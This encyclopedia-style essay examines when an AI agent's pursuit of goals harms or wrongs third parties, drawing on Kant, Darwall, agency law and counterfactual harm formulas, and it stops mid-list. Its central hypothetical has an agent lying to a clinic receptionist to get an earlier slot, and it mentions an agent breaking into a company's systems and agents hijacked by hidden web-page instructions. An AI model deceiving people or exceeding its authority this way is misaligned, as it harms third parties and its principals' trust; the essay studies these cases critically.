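# When an AI agent's pursuit of its goals wrongs the people it affects

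## Harming a person, wronging a person, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from human direction. People use AI agents to write software, trade, buy tickets and deal with offices. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. But the agent's actions also affect people who gave it no instructions and may not know it exists. Moral philosophy has several rival accounts of when those people have grounds for complaint. Philosophers developed most of these accounts for humans who lie, trespass, compete and break promises. The accounts depend on a distinction between harming someone, which means making that person worse off, and wronging someone, which means breaching a duty to that person in particular.

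### What makes a system an agent

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton decline to draw a single line between agents and everything else. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile across seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
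2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or a function that ranks outcomes, and spending resources on them.
3. Expectation: putting the first two together to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the strength of those values or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
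6. Learning: detecting when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all of this more or less without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some agency. They would say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. The systems that now attract attention have much more agency. If a user asks for a cinema ticket for a given evening, an agent built on a language model might look up showings and reviews, consider what the user has liked before, and buy the ticket, all without a prompt for each step.

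Chai and Railton point out that, for now, humans mostly set the end goal, and the system chooses only sub-goals and how to carry out plans. Much of the moral trouble starts with those sub-goals. "Get me a ticket" is an innocent request, but it leaves open whether the system may lie about its user's age to get a discount, or buy ten seats and release nine of them later.

An affected person is anyone whose life the agent's act changes, whether or not they interact with the agent. In a driverless taxi, the passenger is the principal because they set the destination, while a pedestrian at a crossing is an affected person. The passenger can also be affected if the taxi crashes, but a principal had some say in what the system would do.

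### Harm without wrong, and wrong without harm

In the ordinary sense of the word, harm can occur without a culprit. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm, but he thought that nature and bad luck can only block a person's interests and that it takes a human being to "invade" them, which is the usual legal meaning of harm. An AI agent fits neither category very well, so the ordinary sense is more useful here. To harm someone in this sense is to make them worse off by some comparison, though which comparison is disputed. This leaves open whether the victim has a complaint against anybody.

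Harming a person often does not wrong them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the example of people who succeed in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination. They gain from the loss of others, who have wasted their effort and are disappointed. Mill claimed that society recognises no legal or moral right in the losers to be protected from this kind of suffering, because people in general do better if such consequences deter nobody from pursuing their aims. He made an exception for winners who use fraud, treachery or force. One can reach the same verdict without appealing to the general interest, by holding that the loser never had a claim to the place. Some legal philosophers reserve the word "harm" for wrongful setbacks, so they would say that the fair competitor does no harm. This is only a difference in wording, since on either usage the loser is worse off and has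 no complaint.

A person can also be wronged without being harmed. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) takes an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your home with burglary keys that do not damage the lock and naps in your bed. He brings clean pyjamas and a hairnet, weighs too little to wear out the mattress, and leaves everything as he found it. By any ordinary understanding he has done you no harm, but he has plainly wronged you. An AI agent could do much the same if it opened the private letters in a stranger's mailbox to look for one date, without copying or altering anything.

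These cases are a problem for what Healey calls the injury hypothesis, the natural thought that an act wrongs someone because it goes against some interest of theirs. If the nap sets back no interest, the hypothesis implies that it wrongs nobody. Healey considers and rejects a way out based on David Owens's proposal that people have *normative* interests, including an interest in its being true that others wrong them by using their property without permission. Healey replies that this explains very little. Someone could equally claim that you have an interest in a person on another continent not singing nursery rhymes, but until they show how the singing makes your life worse, they have only restated the claim that it wrongs you. Owens's theory also makes these interests depend on social conventions, and Healey finds it very hard to accept the implication that, apart from the harm it causes,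 rape would be a wrong only where a convention made it one.

A simpler defence of the hypothesis holds that people have an interest in control itself, such as deciding who enters their home or reads their letters, and that an intruder sets this interest back even if nothing further follows. Healey has some sympathy with this, but he doubts that we must find a damaged interest in every case to be confident that someone was wronged. He prefers to give up the hypothesis and link wrongs to interests more loosely. Your interests in privacy and autonomy entitle you to reject any rule that would let people use your bed when they like. You may therefore expect them to stay out, and anyone who disappoints that expectation wrongs you, even if the particular visit damages none of your interests. This seems the better answer because it explains why the absence of damage is no excuse without inventing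 a hidden injury. It will not persuade a critic who thinks that an intrusion nobody ever discovers is not wrong, but that critic must also accept that the undiscovered nap is not wrong.

### Duties to someone

The burglar with the hairnet breaches a directed duty, one that he has *to* the owner. Stephen Darwall's *Bipolar Obligation* (2013) illustrates the idea with promising. If you break a promise, a bystander may blame you, but only the person you made it to could have released you beforehand, and only that person can insist on performance, claim an apology or forgive you. More generally, Darwall holds that you have an obligation to someone if and only if that individual has the authority, at their own discretion, to demand that you fulfil it and to hold you personally accountable. He contrasts this with an obligation "period", which anyone, as a member of the moral community, may hold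 you to. There may be obligations of this second sort that nobody in particular can waive, such as a duty not to destroy beauty wantonly or foul the environment. Wronging someone is, other things equal, also wrong, but an act can be wrong without wronging anyone.

Not every moral theory has room for this. Rule consequentialists hold that the right acts are those that the most useful set of rules would require, and they will probably agree that useful rules give promisees special powers over promisers. But on their view, as Darwall notes, the underlying duty is to follow the useful rules, and it isn't owed to the promisee. For rule consequentialists, asking whether an AI agent wronged a particular person is therefore shorthand for asking which rules work best.

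A directed duty is a duty that a moral agent owes to a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that can have duties, and a moral patient is a being to whom others can have them. Adult human beings are normally both, while an infant is only a moral patient. Definitions of a moral patient vary slightly. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, count anything that matters morally for its own sake as a moral patient, and hold that the capacity to become better or worse off is enough to qualify. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Grounds of Moral Status*, refers to moral reasons or requirements to treat a being in certain ways for its own sake. An older version of the entry was more demanding. It added that one can wrong such a being, so someone who acts unjustifiably against an animal's interests wrongs the animal. The addition matters because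 one could accept that an animal's pain is a reason to stop causing it and still deny that the animal has a complaint.

Rational agents form a narrower group than moral patients. A rational agent can set goals, weigh reasons, and agree or refuse based on them. Having the seven capacities above does not by itself make something a rational agent or a moral agent. The sponge larva has some of those capacities but no duties, and philosophers dispute whether any AI agent has duties.

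### Kant's formula and the false promise

Much of the debate about wronging people in pursuit of a goal goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant's Formula of Humanity tells each of us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is essential because people can use each other without doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters using customers to get tips and customers using waiters to get food. Kant took the prohibition to be absolute, so on his view a surgeon may not cut up one unwilling person to save five. He also thought that obeying it was not enough, because someone who shows contempt for a person they are not using at all still fails to treat that person as an end.

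Kant said little about what makes a use "mere" use, so later writers have had to build on his few lines about a false promise. A man borrows money and promises to repay it, with no intention of doing so. Kant remarks that the lender cannot possibly agree to this way of behaving towards him, and so cannot himself "contain the end" of the action. This remark combines an idea about consent with an idea about ends. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing, or refuse it, because the lie hides it from him. He can also hardly share the borrower's immediate aim, which is to have the money and never repay it, while he believes he is making a loan. He might still share the borrower's ultimate aim, which could be to fund cancer research. Philosophers have since turned each idea into a separate test, and the two tests sometimes give different results.

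The formula's ban on treating people merely as means covers only people whom somebody uses. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics* reads the formula as a whole more broadly, as requiring at the very least that any agent your action affects could rationally consent to it. A person can be affected without being used, so it matters exactly what using someone involves.

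### What it is to use someone

On a promising definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on means takes from Samuel Kerstein, you use another person if you intentionally do something to them in order to secure one of your ends. A passenger uses a bus driver in this sense. Benefiting from a person is not enough, so a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing on her route does not use the stranger. Doing something in response to a person, such as frowning at someone who approaches, is not enough either. A bomber pilot who aims only at enemy soldiers, and foresees that bystanders will die, does not use the bystanders, since he does nothing to them intentionally, though they may still have a very serious complaint against him.

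Even this definition is too broad. Suppose an usher at a concert sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator out of the way to reach the child. She intentionally does something to him to achieve her end, yet it seems wrong to say that she uses him. He is in her way, and she would reach the child sooner if he were not there. Kerstein's later account excludes such cases by also requiring that the person who acts intend the other's presence or participation to contribute to the end. The usher does not intend the spectator's presence or participation to help her reach the child.

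The amended account implies that a doctor who treats a patient to save his life thereby uses him, which Derek Parfit, among others, found implausible. Defenders can reply that "using" is not a criticism here, and that a doctor who enrols a patient in a drug trial for the patient's own good does seem to use him. The account also does not settle whether using only a person's cells or social media record counts as using the person. This gap matters for AI agents, which often work with data about people they never interact with.

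### The clinic case

In a hypothetical case, a user tells an AI agent to get the earliest appointment at a clinic. The agent falsely tells the receptionist that the matter is urgent. The receptionist believes it, moves another patient from Tuesday to Friday, and gives the user the Tuesday appointment.

The user is the principal and did not mention lying in the instruction. The agent adopted the lie as a sub-goal, and Chai and Railton say that present systems have freedom in choosing their sub-goals. The affected people who matter most are the receptionist and the patient who lost the Tuesday appointment.

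The agent uses the receptionist, because its plan depends on her hearing the claim, believing it and changing the calendar. Her role in the plan is enough to make this use, even if software has no intentions and so cannot intend her participation. Whether the system has intentions of the kind that could make it blameworthy is a separate question. The agent also deceives her, much as the borrower deceives the lender. But it hardly harms her. She spends a few minutes rearranging a calendar, which is her job, and her life goes on as before unless somebody later reprimands her for it.

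The displaced patient, by contrast, is made worse off but not used. He waits three days longer, perhaps in pain, but the agent's plan would have worked just as well if Tuesday had been empty, and the lie would have been unnecessary. He resembles the spectator on the balcony, except that the agent never touches or addresses him, and the receptionist moves him aside in good faith.

Darwall's test of who can forgive whom separates the receptionist's possible complaint from the patient's. The receptionist can forgive the agent for lying to her, but she cannot forgive the lost appointment on the patient's behalf. It is less clear whether the patient has anything to forgive. If the agent had told no lie and had booked Tuesday before he tried to, he would still have waited until Friday, and on Mill's view he would have had no more of a complaint than the runner-up in an examination. The agent did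 commit fraud, which is one of Mill's exceptions, but it deceived the receptionist and not the patient.

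## Whether an AI agent can wrong anyone

If the AI agent wronged the receptionist by lying to her, it breached a duty it owed her. Software without duties could not have wronged her. The same difficulty arises when driverless cars or autonomous weapons kill people. On a standard view of rights, it is hard to explain how a machine that kills an innocent person violates that person's rights.

The reasoning has three steps:

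1. A person's right against harm corresponds to a duty in others not to inflict it, and others violate the right only by breaching the duty.
2. Current AI systems have no duties. To have duties, a being must be able to understand what it is doing to others and control itself accordingly, which is also why few people ascribe duties to animals or toddlers.
3. So a driverless car that runs over a pedestrian violates no right of hers.

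Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a woman and kills her. The car has no duties, but the people who designed it and put it on the road do, and they may have violated her rights. If the manufacturer tested the car thoroughly, the owner maintained it, and it still swerved for reasons nobody could have predicted, then no human breached a duty either. Apparently nothing violated her rights, even though a machine killed her.

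### Bad luck, rights without agents, and imitation duties

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons and driverless cars have considered several responses. One is to accept the conclusion and say that the pedestrian had bad luck, like someone who dies in a landslide or a shark attack. The objection is that her death is different because the car's software selected a path, whereas nothing selects the outcome when the wind sets a trolley rolling and it kills someone. Rights should also make a difference afterwards. If you violate someone's rights, they can normally claim compensation from you and you may deserve punishment, but nobody has such claims against the weather.

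The point about compensation is weaker than it looks. People can owe compensation without being to blame, for example because they caused the damage or profited from the activity that led to it. If a law made the owners of driverless cars pay for any harm the cars caused, the pedestrian's family would be compensated even if her death was bad luck. But the family would have nobody to punish, and no apology would mean much.

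Another response is to reject the first step. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Thomson defended a view of self-defence on which something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would explain why the pedestrian's family has a stronger claim than the family of someone who dies in a landslide. Jeff McMahan replied that no moral constraint can apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. An AI agent is much more sophisticated than a boulder, but so is a tiger, which perceives, chooses and learns without thereby having duties. To defend Thomson's view, one would need to describe something between the tiger and the adult human that can breach duties even though it cannot fulfil them in the full sense.

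A more practical idea is to build systems that act as though they had duties. This idea draws on John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write appropriate replies in Chinese. In the moral version, following the rulebook leads to decisions that respect people's rights.

Training can already produce something like this. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small language model tuned only to be helpful. They wrote four "constitutions", including a Kantian one that banned treating persons merely as instruments of others' goals. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, and the researchers then trained copies of the small model on the rewritten answers. Even when these examples covered only harassment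 or only illegal acts, the trained models endorsed the general moral outlook of their constitution, though some more consistently than others. The test statements for the Kantian outlook included "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules".

A system can agree that it has a duty without having one. Critics of the rulebook approach say that a moral agent must be able to recognise moral features of a situation as moral, weigh them in cases it wasn't prepared for, and care about getting the answer right. These abilities may matter a great deal in sentencing a criminal and hardly at all in sorting recycling. People who accept this can still want AI agents to follow good rules, because a receptionist who deals with an agent is better off if it tells the truth, whatever the reason. But following rules doesn't settle whether an agent can wrong anyone, because a system without duties that departs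 from its rulebook is malfunctioning, not breaching a duty.

### The people behind the agent

The most natural reply is that humans do the wronging. If a user tells an agent to lie to a clinic, the user wrongs the receptionist through the agent, as he would if he wrote her a dishonest letter. A developer who releases an agent knowing that it tends to lie when lying works is reckless, and one who doesn't know but should have checked is negligent. In the clinic case the user never mentioned lying, so the developer is more likely to be at fault, but the user is also at fault if he reads the record of the call and still keeps the Tuesday appointment.

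People can be negligent about harms they do not foresee in detail. A developer who knows that an agent finds unexpected routes to its goals has foreseen the kind of thing that may go wrong, even without foreseeing this lie. The usual objection is that holding people responsible for the lie underrates the agent's independence, since the agent chose to lie and perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would. This objection remains strong only where everyone took reasonable precautions, as in the pedestrian's case.

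Some philosophers find a breach of duty even there, because they think we owe it to each other to entrust moral decisions only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025) similarly argues that people act wrongly when they hand moral decisions to AI systems, however dependable the results, because this turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. The pedestrian's family would then have someone to complain about. But driverless cars might kill far fewer people than drunk and tired drivers do. If so, banning them would mean more deaths, and it is hard to see why potential victims should prefer that just because a person would be to blame for each one. A duty not to delegate is more plausible for criminal sentencing than for steering a car.

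Lawyers have long dealt with people who act on someone else's behalf. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever sets its goal, while the law of agency also covers the third party with whom the agent deals, such as a seller. That law protects third parties in several ways:

- If an agent with authority discloses the principal, the contract binds the principal, and the third party can judge beforehand whether the principal is likely to pay.
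- If the agent conceals that there is a principal, the third party can treat the agent as the buyer and sue the agent for payment.
- If a principal lets someone appear to have authority, for example by giving them the title of vice-president and a business card, the third party may rely on this, even if the principal never authorised the deal.
- If an agent goes beyond their authority and the third party loses money as a result, the third party can sue the agent.

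Some of these protections depend on the agent having money and something to fear. Riedl and Desai note that a human agent who misbehaves can face financial and even criminal penalties, but a software agent cannot. Their example is bots that book restaurant tables so that their owners can resell the reservations. If no customer turns up and no card guarantees the booking, the restaurant can pursue only the bot's developer, and only if it can identify the developer. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to disclose whom they represent, as part of training them to be honest.

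They also want AI agents to be loyal to their principals except where this would break the law. This rule alone would make things worse for the receptionist, since many lies are legal and a loyal agent might tell them, so honesty has to limit loyalty too. These rules protect the displaced patient even less, because they mainly protect people who do business with an agent, and he made no deal with the agent and never spoke to it.

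### When nobody can find the owner

Even when a human is at fault, the victim may not know which human. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim and the firm hosting the model each have only part of the evidence. Suppose that somebody's badly configured price-monitoring agent floods a company's server with requests. The company can see the traffic, but not which firm's language model is behind it or whose account is paying for the model. The firm that hosts the model has logs for every account, but no efficient way to tell which of its many sessions caused the trouble. When an AI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself, but nobody could attribute it to OpenAI's agent until its investigation was connected with a separate one at OpenAI.

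Investigators can trace single incidents with platform records, payment trails and court orders, but Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them this way. They propose planting a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a support message. An authorised body then asks the model's host to search a narrow window of its logs for that signal and identify the account. The method works even if the agent's own software and tools run on its owner's machines, but it fails if the language model runs there too, because no outside host has logs to search.

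An agent's owner can owe a duty to the person the agent harms even if no one can find the owner, just as a hit-and-run driver wrongs his victim whether or not the police ever find him. But if Darwall is right that a directed duty gives the person it is owed to the authority to demand performance and hold someone responsible, a victim who cannot find the owner cannot use that authority. Even finding the owner's account does not settle who wronged her, because the owner may have been careful and a third person may have hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in a web page it read.

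### Could an AI agent have duties of its own?

The second step of the puzzle, that AI systems have no duties, is also open to dispute. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore 2025) sets out what it calls the standard view of moral agency, taken from Kenneth Himma. On this view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and choose freely, and must be able to recognise moral requirements, such as the requirement not to steal. Both capacities seem to require consciousness, but consciousness is not enough. A bear that takes food from campers is conscious, but it does not deserve blame for theft.

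Semler denies that moral agency requires consciousness. He argues that a being without experiences could have each of the capacities that moral agency plausibly involves: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Intentional action, for example, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. But someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport for Zurich because of it, without the belief feeling like anything.

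Moral concepts look harder for an AI agent to grasp. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a person without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that reads light frequencies. She can sort objects by colour, but she misses connections between colours and moods, so she does not fully understand what "red" means. Semler replies that she still has the concept. She can learn that blue makes people calm and work out that red might suggest anger because of its association with fire and blood. In the same way, a being that feels nothing could learn which acts are wrong and reason about new ones.

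This reply seems right about concepts, but the critic's objection succeeds if even one required capacity depends on feeling. Carissa Véliz, for example, calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that without sentience they lack autonomy and responsiveness to reasons. Semler answers that an agent could know that pain matters morally and detect it from brain activity without feeling anything itself. That explains how an unfeeling system could notice a moral reason, but it does not show that the system could care about that reason, and caring is what critics of the rulebook approach thought was missing.

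Semler also distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, which can act wrongly, from "responsible" moral agents, which can also be accountable for doing so. A man who steals a colleague's dog under coercion still does something wrong, though he may not be responsible for it. Adults also call it wrong when a child punches a classmate. This doesn't seem to be only a way of educating her, since they call it wrong even when no child is listening, and they say the same about psychopaths whom no lesson will improve. To be a deontic agent, a being needs the capacity for intentional action and some moral concepts. A lion can act intentionally but lacks moral concepts, and a patch of ice has neither, even if someone slips on it and gets hurt.

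A merely deontic agent can do wrong without being answerable for it, which is close to what Thomson's view requires. If an AI agent were one, the second step of the puzzle would fail. It is less clear that such an agent could wrong anybody *in particular*. On Darwall's account, you owe something to a person only if that person may hold you accountable, and a merely deontic agent is not accountable. This implies that the child who punches her classmate does not wrong him, which is hard to believe. Either small children are somewhat accountable, or Darwall's condition is too strict.

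Semler nevertheless concludes that existing AI systems are not moral agents of either type, because they have no mental states and therefore cannot act intentionally. Formosa and colleagues argue that AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium that steers towards food, because they pursue objectives that people gave them and because language models do not adapt to new situations as they meet them. The first reason is not very persuasive, since the bacterium did not choose its objective either. The second applies more to a chatbot that answers single questions than to an agent that tries something, reads the result and changes its plan. Chai and Railton's view that agency comes in degrees accounts for such systems better. But this disagreement has little effect on whether AI agents have duties, since a tiger has none even though almost everyone agrees that it is an agent.

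Future systems may be different. Formosa and colleagues illustrate what would have to change with a series of toasters based on a classification by James Moor. An ordinary toaster can burn your hand, so it has morally relevant effects. A better one has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. A third, imaginary toaster turns on its light because it has deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn you. They suggest that a system without consciousness might count as a limited moral agent if it could deliberate and act this way across a wide range of new situations, although they admit that what looks like deliberation may only be sophisticated pattern matching. If being a moral patient requires consciousness, as they find plausible, such a system would have duties to people who had none to it, so it could wrong the receptionist but she could not wrong it.

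### The agent's attitude and the person's treatment

Doubts about what goes on inside a machine are a bigger problem for some accounts of using a person merely as a means than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agent-focused accounts, which concern the one who acts, from patient-focused accounts, which concern the person acted on. Its example is an elderly salesman who believes his company is withholding its latest sales leads to push him into retirement. He tells his office manager, who has the database password, that unless she gets him the leads he will tell everyone in the office that she is a lesbian. Nearly everyone already knows. Company policy also lets any salesperson have the leads on request, and she believes he knows this. She takes the threat for an ill-judged joke and agrees to get them.

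She agrees voluntarily, and she knows what he wants from her. This satisfies a patient-focused test, on which voluntary, informed consent is enough to show that he does not treat her merely as a means. An agent-focused test would ask whether he could reasonably *believe* that she consented voluntarily. He could not, because as far as he knows he has just blackmailed her, so this test does not show that he avoids treating her merely as a means. Some philosophers conclude that he wrongs her without harming her. Thomas Scanlon and Alec Walen would say instead that he shows a bad attitude towards her but does nothing wrong.

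An example of Parfit's supports distinguishing how an agent regards someone from whether it wrongs them. A gangster regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee, and he would treat her in whatever way suited him best. Today it suits him to pay for his coffee and leave. On a rough definition that Parfit considers, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a mere tool, so the gangster treats the barista merely as a means. But he doesn't seem to act wrongly in buying the coffee. Although she might be horrified to learn what he thinks of her, she has no complaint about the purchase.

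Agent-focused accounts are hard to apply to an AI agent because they require facts about its attitudes. Robert Audi's account, for instance, depends on whether someone acts from purely instrumental motives and is disposed not to form any other concern about how they act. Pauline Kleingeld's account of consent also refers to the principles of the person who acts. If software has no motives or principles, these accounts give us no way to distinguish an agent that lies to a receptionist from one that asks her for the next free slot.

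A further problem arises if the wrong lies entirely in the attitude. Many people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, even if this saved five others. If the push is wrong only because of what it reveals about the person who does it, then a robot with no attitudes might be allowed to push him. People could make a wrongful act permissible by having a machine do it, even though the man would die either way.

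Patient-focused accounts avoid this problem. To apply one to the clinic case, we need to know whether the receptionist understood what was happening and could have refused. She did not know that the claim of urgency was false, so she could not refuse what the agent was really doing. This doesn't depend on whether the agent has a mind. It shows that her treatment was objectionable, but not who wronged her. To establish that, we still have to look for a human who breached a duty. Melissa Fahmy's account also avoids attitudes but lacks this advantage, because she holds that you use someone merely as a means if and only if you use them and violate a duty you owe them. On that definition, an AI agent without duties never uses anyone merely as a means, so the original puzzle remains unsolved.

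Parts of the agent-focused accounts still work if we apply them differently. Parfit's rough definition covers both how someone regards a person and what they would do to that person if it served their aims. Testers can study the second in software by running an agent against simulated receptionists and counting how often it lies when a lie would get an earlier appointment. We can apply the test of reasonable belief to the developer by asking whether the developer could reasonably believe that the people the agent calls would consent to how it deals with them.

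Finally, suppose the receptionist sees through the agent's lie, finds that Tuesday is free anyway, and books it. Like the office manager, she has not been used merely as a means, according to the patient-focused consent test. If a human caller had told the lie, we could still think less of him. With the agent, we can at least say that its developer has a fault to fix, since the next receptionist may believe the lie.

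## Harm: making a person worse off

In the clinic case, a patient waits until Friday because an AI agent lied to a receptionist. If the lie harmed him, the obvious explanation is that without it he would have seen the doctor on Tuesday. This explanation relies on the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely discussed account of harm. On this account, an act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. An act benefits someone if and only if they would have been worse off, on balance, without it. The words "on balance" matter because the same act can have both good and bad effects on a person. A dentist who hurts you for ten minutes to spare you a month of toothache benefits you on balance.

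The account requires a comparison but does not fully specify it. If the agent had not lied, it might have made no call, or it might have called and told the truth. The action or outcome we measure harm against is called the default. In informal talk about harm, people often leave the default unstated, but an engineer who wants a machine to avoid harm has to choose one.

### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula that a machine can use. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, so comparing survival rates gives no reason to prefer one treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors favour treatment 1.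 The reason is that anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it.

To capture this difference, one needs to know what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. This requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on background factors that nobody observes. One first uses what actually happened to work out which background factors are likely. One then replaces the actual action with the default, leaves the background factors as they are, and calculates the outcome again. The harm that an action did, once we know how things turned out, is:

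```
h(a, x, y; M) = ∫ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)} dy*
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is the action that the agent took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history.
- y is the outcome that followed, and y* is an outcome that might have followed from the default.
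- M is the causal model, and Y_ā is whatever outcome the default would have produced.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) is the probability, given everything that did happen, that the default would have led to y*.
- U measures how good a combination of action, context and outcome is for the person.
- max{0, ...} takes the larger of zero and the difference in utility, so possibilities in which the person would have been worse off under the default count as zero and do not cancel out any harm.
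- ∫ adds up the results for every possible y*.

Harm, h, is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, averaged over the ways things might have gone. The formula for benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

To apply this to the two treatments, Richens and colleagues assume that patients differ in three statistically independent traits. Half of patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment. Two fifths are resistant to treatment 1, and one fifth are allergic to treatment 2. The default is no treatment, and a patient's utility is 1 if they live and 0 if they die.

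Under treatment 1, only patients who are resistant and not robust die, and they make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the total. They would also have died untreated, so the expected harm is 0. Under treatment 2, the allergic patients die, who also make up 0.2 of the total. But half of them were robust and would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects harm and benefit to ordinary expected utility, where E stands for an expected value:

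```
E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x; M] − E[h | a, x; M]
```

The gain in expected utility over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This is because benefit counts how much better off the person is than under the default, and harm counts how much worse off, so subtracting harm from benefit gives the whole difference. In the example, both treatments raise survival from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4, because it saves four fifths of the patients who would otherwise have died, and a harm of 0.1.

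### Giving harm more weight than benefit

It follows from the theorem that an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose that it should maximise a harm-penalised utility instead:

```
V(a, x, y; M) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y; M)
```

Here λ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion. If λ is 0, the agent is indifferent to harm. If λ is 1, it needs two units of extra benefit to make up for each extra unit of harm, and in general it needs 1 + λ. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses treatment 1 if λ is positive.

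Harm aversion is different from caution. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by twenty, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. It treats every fall in the market as though it had caused it. A harm-averse assistant never cancels. It makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above roughly 12, but with a lower λ it still multiplies the investment by twenty.

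Richens and colleagues prove that no fix such as giving a lower score to deaths that follow treatment 2 can replace this modelling in every setting. Their result covers any objective that scores an agent only on the context, its action and the outcome that actually occurs. An action does needless harm if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person in expectation. Unless the person cares so much about which action the agent takes that the outcome hardly matters, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can do needless harm. Retraining the agent under the new conditions does not help, because actions with very different harms can produce identical statistics, as the treatments do. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not that a deployed system is likely to encounter it.

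To find out how much benefit is lost by avoiding harm, Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. They measured harm relative to taking no drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no harm aversion (λ = 0) and 17.3 mg a day with λ = 100. In a separate calculation, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

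These results come from a model, and no patient took the lower dose as part of the work. Harm here means only that symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, so side effects do not count. The model also assumes that a patient's unexplained ups and downs would have been the same with or without the drug. No trial can check this, because nobody can observe one patient in both conditions at the same time.

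Harm aversion is also hard to apply to the clinic case because Richens and colleagues let U describe the preferences of the "user". In medicine, the person the agent serves is usually also the person it might harm, but the clinic's displaced patient is not the agent's user. If U covers only the user's interests, the lie counts as harmless, however large λ is. To protect the displaced patient, a designer would have to add a separate term for harm to him and decide, without help from the formula, how much of that harm a benefit to the user can outweigh.

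### People who would have suffered anyway

The counterfactual account gives strange results when the victim faces more than one threat. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone deciding whether to bomb a camp. Rebels are about to attack a nearby refugee camp and kill everyone in it, and the drone's only aim is to protect the refugees. But it confuses the two camps and kills the refugees. Because the rebels would have killed them if the drone had done nothing, the account implies, implausibly, that the drone did not harm them. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause brings about an outcome before another cause can.

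The same problem arises for causation in general, and Beckers and colleagues borrow a solution from Joseph Halpern's earlier work. On his definition of actual causation, an act caused an outcome if, holding certain other facts fixed as they actually were, the outcome would have been different without the act. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him, but it didn't, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball does not kill him and take away the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The same reasoning applies to the drone. The rebels did not kill the refugees, and if we hold that fixed and take away the bombs, the refugees live.

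Beckers and colleagues then define harm by two conditions:

- The person ends up below a default utility, which is a level of well-being that serves as the standard of comparison.
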